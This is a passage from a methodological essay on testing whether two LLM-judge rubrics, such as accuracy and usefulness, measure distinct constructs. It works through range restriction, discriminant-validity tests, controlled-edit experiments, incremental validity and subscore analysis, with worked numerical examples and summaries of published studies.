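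This problem is worse with two rubrics. If an evaluator subtracts the average of A and B from each score to remove "overall quality", the two remainders will have a correlation of exactly −1, whatever the rubrics measure. Controlling for model size and release date avoids this problem because neither is calculated from the scores.

### Comparing only similar models

Comparing only models of similar strength to avoid these effects can make two rubrics look more distinct than they are. A narrower range of quality lowers the correlation, as it did among the 100 answers that scored best on A.

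With the pooled correlation of 0.80 and both scores scaled to a variance of 1, the line that predicts B from A accounts for 0.64 of B's variance, and the errors account for the other 0.36. Suppose the evaluator keeps only answers in a narrow band of quality, which halves the standard deviation of A.

1. The line has the same slope as before, but half the spread in A means a quarter of the variance, so A now accounts for 0.64 / 4 = 0.16.
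2. The errors still have a variance of 0.36, so B's total variance is 0.52.
3. A accounts for 0.16 / 0.52 = 31% of the variance in B, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.55.

The share of B's variance that A leaves unexplained has gone from 36% to 69%.

This can happen without any deliberate selection. Krakauer found that the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 among the eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer attributes the fall to the arrival of reasoning models, which gained more on some benchmarks than on others, but also notes that frontier models were reaching the maximum scores on older benchmarks, which removes the variance a correlation needs. Four models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

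*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) shows how hard a low correlation can be to interpret. Teams of AI agents wrote 86 business reports about gaming laptops, two for each of 43 products. For one report in each pair, a manager agent could send work back for revision, and for the other it could only comment. Five language models scored every report from 1 to 5 on six criteria, three of which (structure, coherence and conciseness) made up a composite called "Writing Clarity".

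Over the 86 reports, the criteria for clear writing correlated weakly with one another, at 0.07, 0.15 and 0.21. The three criteria for usefulness correlated even less, between −0.11 and 0.09. Agachan and colleagues concluded that the composites average "genuinely distinct signals" and advised reporting each criterion separately.

The advice is sensible, but the study did not test why the correlations were low, and its design suggests several other causes:

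- **Little variation between reports.** The teams used the same roles, the same pool of models and the same required sections, and all the products were laptops with the same graphics chip. Between 84% and 88% of reports scored at least 4.5 out of 5 on structure.
- **Noisy scores.** Krippendorff's alpha between the judges was only 0.08 to 0.17 for Writing Clarity, partly because one judge was much harsher than the rest. If the panel's average scores had a reliability of 0.40, for example, a correlation of 0.21 would rise to 0.53 after Spearman's correction.
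- **Less halo.** Each judge scored each criterion in a separate prompt, and averaging five judges dilutes any one judge's general impression.

With 86 reports, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.21 runs from about 0.00 to 0.40, so sampling error does not explain the gap from 0.80. If the same judges also scored reports from much weaker models and the correlations rose sharply, the lack of variation among the original reports would explain much of why the correlations were low. But adding weaker models would also add differences in general ability, so the evaluator would need to look at the correlation within each model as well.

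### Ten models are only ten observations

The precision of a model-level correlation depends mainly on the number of models. For ten models and a correlation of 0.80, Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.95. The two rubrics would share 12% of their variance at the lower end and 90% at the upper end. With five models, the smallest number that Epoch AI allowed, the interval for the same correlation is −0.28 to 0.99. Scoring a thousand more answers per model would make each model's average more precise but would not narrow these intervals much.

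The real uncertainty is probably larger because models are not independent. Models from one developer share training data and methods, and many open models are modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models from a public leaderboard to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates, while Kearns kept nearly every model on a later version of the same leaderboard. Ten models from three developers may be closer to three independent observations than to ten.

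The individual answers give a much more precise estimate of the correlation within models. If 60% of the variance lies between the ten models and the model averages are perfectly correlated, a pooled correlation of 0.80 implies a within-model correlation of 0.50. With 20 answers from each model, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 0.39 to 0.60. The calculation only requires a record of which model wrote each answer, which evaluators normally have.

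Published averages are sometimes enough to tell whether a correlation comes from differences between models or between outputs of the same model. In the migraine study, the four chatbots barely differed in average accuracy, so most of the 0.77 correlation between accuracy and overall quality probably comes from differences between answers by the same chatbot.

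## How can one test whether two rubrics measure different constructs?

Psychologists have a name for the mistake of inferring different constructs from different labels: the jangle fallacy. (The jingle fallacy is the reverse, assuming that two measures with the same label measure the same thing.)

### Grit and conscientiousness

A well-known case is grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth described as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Psychologists already studied conscientiousness, which covers being hard-working, organised and dependable. Duckworth claimed that grit "beats the pants off" older measures at predicting success.

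*Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 584 results from 88 samples covering 66,807 people. Grit scores correlated very strongly with conscientiousness, but only moderately with performance and with staying in a course or job. Credé, Tynan and Harms concluded that the construct validity of grit was in question.

One half of the grit scale, perseverance of effort, helped to predict academic performance even after the researchers controlled for conscientiousness. It also predicted high-school grades better than the overall grit score did, according to Iowa State University (2016), where Credé worked. Grit overlapped heavily with conscientiousness, but perseverance added useful information, while the other half of the scale, consistency of interest, weakened the prediction.

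According to an article in the magazine Nautilus, many of the studies Duckworth cited never compared grit with conscientiousness, its most obvious competitor. That is why the overlap went unnoticed. The same can happen with rubrics. Showing that a new usefulness rubric correlates weakly with a grammar check does not establish that it measures something new. It should be compared with the existing rubric most likely to measure the same thing.

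### What counts as "different"

Researchers use the term "discriminant validity" for evidence that two measures capture different things. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, reviewed how articles in three leading journals of organisational research used the term between 2013 and 2016. Most of the articles didn't define it, and all of them treated it as a yes-or-no matter.

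Two measures have discriminant validity if the correlation between them, after correcting for measurement error and ignoring its sign, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. The phrase "low enough" deliberately leaves room for judgement. The definition applies to measures, not constructs, so accuracy and usefulness may be distinct ideas even if rubrics A and B fail to distinguish them.

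### Five tests on the same scores

Most of the standard tests need several scores per rubric. Suppose rubrics A and B each consist of five questions, and a judge scores 200 answers on all ten questions. Any two questions from the same rubric correlate at 0.53, and any two from different rubrics correlate at 0.50. The total scores for A and B then correlate at 0.80, and each total has a reliability of 0.85. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation between the totals is 0.94.

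| Test | A and B pass if | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | its whole interval lies below 0.85 or 0.90 | 0.94, interval from 0.875 to just above 1 | Fail |
| HTMT ratio | the ratio is below 0.85 or 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.53 = 0.94 | Fail |
| Fornell-Larcker rule | variance explained in the average question exceeds the squared corrected correlation | 0.53 against 0.89 | Fail |
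| Square root of reliability | it exceeds the corrected correlation | 0.92 against 0.94 | Fail |
| One factor against two | two factors fit significantly better | chi-square difference of 7.9, threshold 3.84 | Pass |

An author can describe A and B as statistically distinct only by reporting the last row alone. The tests differ in their assumptions and strictness.

**The corrected correlation** is the only one of the five methods that works when each rubric yields a single score. Rönkkö and Cho consider it useful then, with reliability estimated from repeated scoring or agreement between raters. The correction assumes that nothing else, such as a judge's general impression, moves both scores in the same direction.

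**The HTMT (heterotrait-monotrait) ratio** divides the average correlation between questions from different rubrics by the average correlation between questions from the same rubric. Jörg Henseler and colleagues introduced it to marketing research in 2015. Rönkkö and Cho proved that it equals the older correlation corrected for unreliability, computed with a reliability formula that assumes all of a rubric's questions are equally good. When that assumption fails, the ratio is too high. In their simulations with questions of very unequal quality, the ratio averaged 0.88 when the true correlation was 0.80.

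**The Fornell-Larcker rule** (1981) requires the share of variance that a rubric's underlying quality explains in an average question to exceed the squared corrected correlation between the rubrics. That share is 0.53 here, so A and B would pass only if their corrected correlation were below 0.73. Adding more questions of the same standard would make the totals more reliable but would not change the 0.53, so it would not help the rubrics pass.

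The rule fails in both directions. Rönkkö and Cho give one pair of measures that correlate 0.75 and break the rule, and another pair that correlate 0.91 and satisfy it because each question is very reliable. The rule is still popular. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, found it in 43 of 79 articles that developed new scales, none of which allowed for sampling error. They want researchers to stop using it for this purpose, which seems right.

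**Comparing one factor with two** uses confirmatory factor analysis, which models the score on each question as a multiple of an unobserved quality, the factor, plus noise. The analyst fits two versions of the model. In the first, A's five questions share one factor, B's share another, and the analyst estimates the correlation between the two factors from the data. In the second, all ten questions share a single factor. If the first version fits significantly better, the analyst concludes that there are two constructs. The first version would fit significantly better on 200 answers that matched the correlations above exactly.

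### Why "significantly below 1" is a weak standard

The two-factor test can only reject the idea that the corrected correlation is exactly 1. As Rönkkö and Cho observe, it does this with great power. Given enough data it will flag a correlation of 0.98, although nobody could sensibly interpret two qualities that closely related as distinct. Pieters and colleagues ran simulations to see how high a correlation can go before the 95% interval reaches 1:

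| Sample size | Correlation that still passes as "below 1" |
|---|---|
| 100 | up to about 0.92 |
| 500 | up to about 0.96 |
| 1,000 | up to about 0.98 |

The same thing happens in the invented example. When the evaluator estimates reliability by rescoring the answers, the interval around 0.94 just includes 1. With 2,000 answers, it would run from roughly 0.92 to 0.96 and exclude 1. An evaluator could therefore make the rubrics "distinct" by collecting more answers, without changing either rubric.

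Incidental wording and prompt layout can also keep the corrected correlation between two versions of a *single* rubric slightly below 1. Suppose the judge scores A's five questions in one response and B's five in another. Questions answered in the same response share some noise. If that noise makes up 3% of each score's variance, it raises the correlations within each rubric from 0.50 to 0.53, which accounts for the whole gap between the two figures in the example. The two-factor model would then fit better than a one-factor model even if all ten questions measured one quality.

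An evaluator can test whether rubrics A and B measure different constructs by rewording A and running the new version through the same procedure. If A and its reworded version correlate at 0.95 after correction, then a correlation of 0.94 between A and B does not show that B measures a different construct.

### Where to put the cut-off

Rönkkö and Cho recommend testing the factor correlation against a cut-off lower than 1. The analyst either checks whether the correlation's whole confidence interval lies below the cut-off, or compares the fitted model with one that fixes the correlation at the cut-off. They also propose grading the result instead of giving a single verdict. A correlation below 0.80 indicates no problem, 0.80 to 0.90 a marginal one, 0.90 to 1 a moderate one, and a correlation that the data cannot distinguish from 1 a severe one.

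When reliability is estimated by rescoring, A and B get the severe grade because the interval around 0.94 reaches 1. With the second judge from the earlier example, the corrected correlation was 0.89, which appears marginal. The answers and rubrics are the same in both cases, but the grade depends on which error the correction removes, so an author who reports a grade also needs to report the kind of reliability used.

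Pieters and colleagues object to any fixed cutoff below 1. Researchers have proposed 0.70, 0.71, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, so an author can pick whichever one the data satisfy. Simulations do not help much. One influential study assumed that a true correlation of 0.75 was acceptable and one of 0.90 was not, which more or less guaranteed a cutoff in between, and it recommended 0.85. In a survey of 394 people, two facets of consumer minimalism (owning few things and liking sparse design) had a factor correlation of 0.78, which is convincingly below 0.90 but not convincingly below 0.80.

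An alternative cutoff for the correlation between two constructs is the square root of a scale's reliability, which is the correlation between the scale's scores and the quality behind them. A construct should have more in common with its own measure than with another construct. For A and B the cutoff is 0.92, and the correlation between the two constructs is 0.94, so they fail this test.

This standard comes from the data, so it changes with the precision of the scores. Averaging four scores per answer would raise it to 0.98, and the rubrics would then pass even though their corrected correlation would still be 0.94. The criterion shows whether the scores are precise enough to separate two qualities, but not how different the qualities are. A fixed cut-off is arbitrary, but it does not change when the judge scores each answer more times.

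For rubrics, the sensible course is to publish the corrected correlation with its interval and let readers apply their own cutoff. A larger limitation of all five tests is that they take the pattern of correlations as given, although it depends on the judge, the format and the models that wrote the answers.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind on AI evaluations. They evaluated 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. If the benchmarks measure those concepts, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

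Eight benchmarks were excluded first, leaving 48 for the rankings. On four of the excluded benchmarks, the best model scored barely above the median one, so there was little ranking to compare. On the other four, scores depended on whether a model followed the required answer format. One told models to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

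Desai and colleagues also compared one trait with two, using the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. The procedure is a relative of the one-factor test:

1. Take two benchmarks and record which model answered which item correctly.
2. Hide 20% of these results.
3. Fit a model of the rest in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the language model's trait minus the item's difficulty. One version gives each language model a single trait for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate trait for each.
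4. Predict the hidden results with both versions. Measure accuracy by the probability that a correct answer received a higher prediction than an incorrect one.
5. Subtract. A gain near zero means that one trait describes both benchmarks as well as two do.

One advantage of predicting held-out results over running a significance test is that a second trait is kept only if it improves the predictions.

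| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The benchmark results did not distinguish knowledge from reasoning. The evidence for separate traits was slightly stronger for two reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. The rankings did not distinguish between capability concepts in general either, except for summarisation.

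Desai and colleagues found that the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" add nothing to a comparison of models, but this is not enough to conclude that the two are one construct. Each trait is a single number per language model, so the item-level test still only compares 53 models' relative scores. Models with more general capability tend to score higher on almost everything, and they acknowledge that their analysis does not remove this effect. The analysis also does not settle whether knowledge and reasoning differ within one model's answers.

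Refusal and over-refusal were the most clearly separated pair of concepts. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it avoids declining harmless ones. For this pair, a two-trait model outperformed a one-trait model by 0.062, the largest margin of any pair.

This result is less clear than it looks because refusal and over-refusal are strongly inversely related, so models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. The shared-trait version cannot represent an inverse relation. Desai and colleagues explain in a footnote that they reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but they do not mention doing so for over-refusal. A single trait, general caution, would push the two scores in opposite directions and might account for much of the 0.062. Rönkkö and Cho's definition ignores the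 sign, so a correlation near −1 is as bad as one near 1. Reporting both scores is still useful for decisions, since a model that refuses everything would get full marks if only refusal were scored, but that is not evidence of two constructs.

### When the format matters more than the concept

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, and for refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations between rankings were frequently zero or negative. Benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. This is an example of the jingle fallacy, or at least a sign that "bias" covers several things.

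The best-documented case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One of its items states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that the average size of BBQ accuracy's correlations was 0.15 larger with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

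The same procedure can also confirm that a benchmark's label is accurate. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, was far closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with differences between 0.52 and 0.62. An author could test a new rubric this way with little effort by scoring some answers with the new rubric, two or three established rubrics for the same quality, and two or three for the closest rival quality, then checking which group the new rubric is closer to.

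The finding most relevant to rubrics is that a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues modeled the correlation between each pair using whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. When they classified formats as multiple choice, exact matching or scoring by a language-model judge, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they only distinguished judge-scored benchmarks from all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared (−0.058).

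Two benchmarks that both rely on a language-model judge tend to rank models alike, even when they are meant to measure different things. This is Campbell and Fiske's concern about shared methods, on a larger scale. The finding doesn't prove that the judges cause the similarity, because formats weren't assigned to concepts at random and judge-scored benchmarks may resemble each other in other ways. Still, rubrics A and B share a judge, a format and a prompt style, so their 0.80 correlation is weak evidence about how closely accuracy and usefulness are related.

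### Change one quality and see which rubric moves

Better analysis of correlations can only partly show whether two rubrics measure different constructs. A more direct test is to edit one quality of an answer, leave the other unchanged, and score both versions on both rubrics. The results might look like this, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Average change on A | Average change on B |
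|---|---|---|
| Insert a factual error | −12 | −3 |
| Scramble the order of the paragraphs | −1 | −10 |
| Swap some words for synonyms | 0 | 0 |

These numbers would be strong evidence that the judge can distinguish the quality A measures from the one B measures. If both edits lowered both scores by about the same amount, the rubrics would be interchangeable for these purposes. The synonym row is a control that shows how much the scores move when nothing relevant has changed.

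Because the evaluator compares each answer with its own edited copy, the topic, the author and the general quality of the answer cancel out. It no longer matters that good models write answers that are both accurate and useful. The comparison is also precise. If each score has noise of nearly 4 points, the difference between two scores has noise of about 5.5 points. Averaging over 200 answers reduces this to 0.4 points if the edit affects every answer equally.

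The evaluator should decide in advance which score changes to expect. A wrong dose makes medical advice less useful as well as less accurate, so a 3-point drop on B, the usefulness rubric, may be correct rather than a halo effect. The experiment can't test whether the rubrics are distinct if the evaluator would accept any pattern of scores as evidence that they are.

### Judges may miss the edit

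In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues used controlled edits to test how seven language-model judges assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the scope of the claim, for example from "some" cases to "all", or from one population to a larger one. Others kept the scope but strengthened the claim by deleting a "may", dropping a condition or adding an intensifier. Control edits changed only the formatting, register or order of clauses.

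Three people, who did not know which sentence had been edited, judged whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed. Of 288 edits meant to change it, 246 passed this check. The check was essential for the controls too. An early batch of padded sentences contained phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new, and people read most of them as changing the claim. Rewriting the instructions three times did not fix this, but a fixed list of forbidden phrases did.

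Changing one quality while holding another fixed is difficult. Chen and colleagues dropped the two kinds of control that lengthened sentences because annotators could not agree whether adding detail to a sentence changes its claim.

The judges graded each sentence, and the researchers set a threshold for each judge that kept at least 90% of its control verdicts unchanged. On average, the judges correctly kept their verdict on 94.5% of control edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of edits that altered the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, detecting 56.1% of these edits, while Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3%. All seven judges detected edits that widened a claim's scope more often than edits that made it stronger (38.3% against 26.2% on average), although the gap was negligible for one judge. They detected removed hedges 21% of the time.

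If an inserted error doesn't change the accuracy score in the experiment on A and B, rubric A may measure something other than accuracy, or the judge may have missed the error. Expert scores on a sample of the same pairs would distinguish between these explanations. A judge's stability is not evidence of validity, since a judge that gave every answer a 70 would be perfectly stable.

### Outputs of known quality

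An evaluator can also generate answers at chosen quality levels instead of editing existing ones. *JudgmentBench* (2026) does this for 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting a closing checklist or analysing a motion to dismiss. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions, with instructions to make six qualities (including precision, completeness and nuance) "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience then assessed them. For some tasks, a lawyer scored the three versions with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. For others, the lawyer compared the versions in pairs and chose the better one.

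The researchers checked how well each method recovered the intended order. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubrics, a gap of 0.758 with a 95% interval of 0.494 to 1.021. The comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for the rubrics. The rubric scores spread over the full range rather than bunching at the top. Comparisons also did better when GPT-5.4 replaced the lawyers.

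The gap may overstate the weakness of rubrics. As *JudgmentBench* acknowledges, instructions to write an "excellent" memo may leave marks of style that a person comparing two memos notices without weighing the substance. The quality levels were also close, since GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one only 69% of the time. Still, when experts used rubrics written by experts, their scores barely reflected a difference that the same experts could see.

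A rubric that responds to almost nothing will correlate weakly with every other rubric, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that two rubrics measure different constructs. Before comparing them, an evaluator needs evidence that each one responds to the quality it is meant to measure.

*JudgmentBench* cannot show whether different criteria respond to different qualities, because all six qualities rose and fell together. A test of this should vary the qualities separately. For the invented example, an evaluator could build the 200 answers in four groups of 50: accurate and clear, accurate but muddled, wrong but clear, and wrong and muddled. Accuracy and clarity would then be unrelated by design. If the differences between the groups are large and the judge distinguishes the two qualities, the correlation between A and B should fall far below 0.80. If it stays near 0.80, it must come from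 the rubrics or the judge rather than the answers.

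## Does the second rubric add information?

Two rubrics that measure nearly the same construct may still be worth using together if they predict something important better than one does alone. Suppose users act on each of the 200 answers, and the evaluator records how well they do. Their success is an outside outcome because it doesn't depend on the judge's scores. The incremental validity of rubric B is how much better scores on A and B together predict this outcome than scores on A alone.

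### What a second predictor contributes

Suppose A and B each correlate 0.60 with the users' success and 0.80 with each other. A alone explains 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in the outcome. If the rubrics were unrelated, their shares would add up to 72%. Because they overlap, the best weighted sum of the two scores explains

R² = (a² + b² − 2abr) / (1 − r²),

where a and b are the correlations of A and B with the outcome, and r is the correlation between the rubrics. Here that is (0.36 + 0.36 − 0.576) / 0.36 = 0.40, so B raises the explained variance from 36% to 40%. In points, the typical prediction error shrinks by about 3%.

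The gain from B is (b − ar)² / (1 − r²). The product ar, which is 0.48 here, is the correlation B would have with the outcome merely by resembling A. What B adds depends on how far its actual correlation lies from 0.48, in either direction:

| Correlation of B with the outcome | Variance that A and B explain together | Gain over A alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 45% | 9 points |
| 0.48 | 36% | 0 points |
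| 0.60 | 40% | 4 points |
| 0.70 | 49% | 13 points |

In the first row, B adds information even though it predicts the outcome poorly on its own, because the best prediction gives it a negative weight. Among equally accurate answers, those that seem more useful would lead to worse results, perhaps because users are less likely to check polished answers. A correlation of 0.80 between two rubrics is compatible with all four rows, so you can't tell from it how much the second rubric adds.

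### The same gain from a single construct

The rise from 36% to 40% might suggest that usefulness matters to users over and above accuracy. But exactly the same numbers arise if A and B are two wordings of one accuracy rubric, each with a reliability of 0.80, since noise alone then holds their correlation at 0.80:

1. Noise-free accuracy scores would explain 0.36 / 0.80 = 45% of the variance in the outcome. The noise in A reduces this to 36%.
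2. Averaging A and B cancels some of the noise. The average has a reliability of (2 × 0.80) / (1 + 0.80) = 0.89.
3. The average therefore explains 0.45 × 0.89 = 40%.

B improves the prediction because it is a second noisy measure of accuracy. With 200 answers, a regression on both scores would give B a weight of 0.33 with a standard error of 0.09 (p < 0.001). This shows that B's scores help predict the outcome, but it is no evidence that B measures anything other than accuracy.

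The better prediction is still worth having, but the fair comparison is with scoring A twice. If A has a reliability of 0.85, as in the running example, two scorings of A explain 0.72 / 1.85 = 38.9% of the variance. A and B together explain 40%, so about three points of the four-point gain over A alone come from having a second scoring, and only one comes from using a different rubric.

### How often a regression misleads

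Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. People buy more ice cream on hot days, and more people drown. In simulated data for 120 days, sales and drownings correlated 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions of this second analysis, ice cream sales appeared to predict drowning "over and above" heat 92% of the time.

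For rubrics, the equivalent mistake is to control for a noisy accuracy score and conclude that usefulness matters separately. Usefulness might predict users' success only because useful answers tend to be accurate. Controlling for the noisy score removes only part of this effect, and the rest remains in the coefficient for usefulness. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a predictor with no contribution of its own would reach significance, which should happen 5% of the time.

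| Sample size | True correlations | False positives, reliability 0.40 | False positives, reliability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The second column gives the correlation of the real cause with both the useless predictor and the outcome. Larger samples make false positives more likely because they make it easier to detect any association, including one that remains only because the scores are noisy. The false positive rate usually peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. It is low for very noisy scores because they correlate with almost nothing, and for very precise scores because controlling for them works.

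Two scores can both be significant in the same regression even when they measure a single construct, although researchers also argue that such a result means the constructs must be distinct. Westfall and Yarkoni considered two scores that measure one construct with a reliability of 0.80, where the construct correlates 0.50 with the outcome. With 300 observations, both scores were significant more than 65% of the time. Those scores correlate at 0.80, as A and B do. In the invented example, the outcome depends more strongly on the construct, so 200 answers would be enough for both scores to be significant about nine times in ten.

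Replacing an old rubric with a new one calls for a direct test of the difference between their contributions. If the new rubric is judged better because only it is significant in a regression that includes both, the false-positive rate typically climbs to between 50% and 65% at some sample size when the two are equally good.

### Building the noise into the model

Westfall and Yarkoni propose structural equation modelling as a remedy. It predicts the outcome from the constructs behind the scores and treats part of each score's variance as noise. If a rubric has several questions, the model can estimate the noise from how well the answers agree. If it gives a single score, the analyst has to supply that score's reliability, and should repeat the analysis over a range of plausible values to see where the conclusion changes.

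They tried this on data from 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did things such as playing chess or yelling at strangers. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and theorists regard the two versions of each as essentially the same trait. Ordinary regressions suggested that both versions independently predicted many of the 60 kinds of behaviour, but the structural models almost never showed this.

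After the correction, neuroticism in one questionnaire and emotionality in the other, which are supposed to be similar but not identical, both still contributed. The result for agreeableness depended on the assumed reliability. Both versions predicted illegal drug use only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92, but the estimated values were 0.73 and 0.79.

When A and B each have a reliability of 0.85, the correction barely changes B's weight, from 0.33 to 0.36. But the weight's standard error grows from 0.09 to about 0.35, so the evaluator can no longer tell the weight from zero. The error grows because the model can separate the rubrics only by the repeatable part of the difference between their scores, which accounts for 0.10 of that difference's variance of 0.40.

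An evaluator would need roughly 1,400 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a weight of that size, and more if the reliability is uncertain. Simulations by Westfall and Yarkoni gave results in line with this. When the control variable overlapped heavily with the predictor, detecting a small separate contribution (a partial correlation of 0.1) took about 800 observations if the control variable was measured without error, 1,600 if its reliability was 0.80, and tens of thousands if its reliability was 0.40. If the true reliability of A and B is 0.80, no sample is large enough, because nothing repeatable distinguishes the two scores.

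### Is B's score worth reporting separately?

Evaluators often have no outside outcome to check the rubrics against, but they can still ask whether to report A and B separately or as one composite. Publishers of educational tests face this decision when they choose whether to give students a partial mark, called a subscore, for a topic such as algebra as well as a mark for mathematics.

An answer's true score on B is the repeatable part of its score. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed that B's observed score is worth reporting only if it predicts this true score with less error than the composite does.

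It may seem impossible for B's own score to lose. But the composite contains two readings, so it has less noise, and if A and B measure nearly the same thing, the reading on A is nearly as good as another on B. For A and B, with r = 0.80 and reliabilities of 0.85, the calculation is:

1. B's own score explains 85% of the variance in B's true score. This share is always equal to the reliability.
2. A noise-free composite would explain (1 + 0.94) / 2 = 97% of that variance, where 0.94 is the corrected correlation between the rubrics.
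3. The actual composite, A + B, has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.80 = 3.60. Noise accounts for 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 of it, so its reliability is 3.30 / 3.60 = 0.917.
4. The composite therefore explains 0.97 × 0.917 = 89% of the variance in B's true score.

The composite does better, 0.89 to 0.85, so the combined score for accuracy and usefulness is the better guide to how useful an answer is. Reporting B separately would be slightly misleading.

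If the corrected correlation is 0.70, the observed correlation is 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595. A noise-free composite would explain (1 + 0.70) / 2 = 85% of the variance in B's true score. The actual composite has a variance of 3.19 and a reliability of 2.89 / 3.19 = 0.906, so it explains 0.85 × 0.906 = 77%. B's own score explains 85%, so it predicts B's true score better than the composite does.

With a reliability of 0.85 for both rubrics, the two methods tie at a corrected correlation of 0.86. The 95% interval for the corrected correlation between A and B starts just above that, at about 0.875, so the verdict against B is only just secure. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method does not account for sampling error, and *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to apply standard significance tests.

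The corrected correlation at which the tie occurs rises with reliability. If both reliabilities are 0.70, B's own score is worth reporting only when the corrected correlation is below 0.74. If they are 0.95, it is worth reporting at corrected correlations up to 0.95. In the running example, an evaluator who averages four scorings of A and four of B would reverse the verdict, even though the rubrics and their corrected correlation of 0.94 would be unchanged. B's own score would then be the better predictor, by 0.958 to 0.949. Haberman's test therefore evaluates the scores an evaluator actually has. Unlike the tests for distinct constructs, it allows for a real difference that is too small to detect with those scores.

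A compromise between reporting B alone and reporting the composite is to estimate B's true score from both rubrics. The most accurate estimate weights B at 0.58 and A at 0.33 and explains 90% of the true score's variance. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, recommend that publishers consider such weighted averages, but acknowledge that the public may dislike a reading score that depends partly on writing.

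Haberman's test does not involve an outside outcome, but it is related to incremental validity. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) proves that the share of an outcome's variance that a subscore explains beyond the total cannot exceed the reliability of the part of the subscore that the total fails to predict. For B, that part is half the difference between the two scores, and its reliability is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. B could therefore add at most 25 percentage points to the variance the composite explains, and only if the outcome depended entirely on this difference. When A and B both correlate 0.60 with the outcome, B adds nothing, because the equally weighted composite already explains all of the 40% that the two scores explain together.

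### How often separate scores pass

Sinharay and colleagues applied the test to an exam for prospective primary-school teachers, with 30 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects. The figures are shares of the variance in each subject's true score:

| Subject | Explained by the subject's own score | Explained by the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 71% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 85% | 76% |
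| Social studies | 67% | 74% |
| Science | 72% | 79% |

Only the mathematics score passed. Reading, social studies and science are different subjects, so a failure does not mean that two labels refer to the same thing.

They also built three short forms of the exam from its mathematics and science questions, with ten questions per subject. Of the 6,035 people who scored in roughly the bottom quarter in science on one form, 34% scored above that level on another and 49% did on the third. Science scores on two of the forms correlated at 0.42. The total score on one form predicted the science score on the other better, with a correlation of 0.50, even though half of its questions were about mathematics. Similarly, an AI company that retrains a model because it scored poorly on one criterion of a short checklist risks acting on a weakness that another short checklist might not show.

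Subscores often fail this check. Sinharay and colleagues report a survey of 25 tests, 16 of which had no subscore that passed. To pass in simulations, a subscore generally needed about 20 questions and a corrected correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. A 2024 book by Haberman, Sinharay and two colleagues examined 36 tests that report subscores. Edwards (2025), in *Book Review*, says fewer than one in four were useful and thinks the likely reason is that test makers are good at writing tests that measure one thing.

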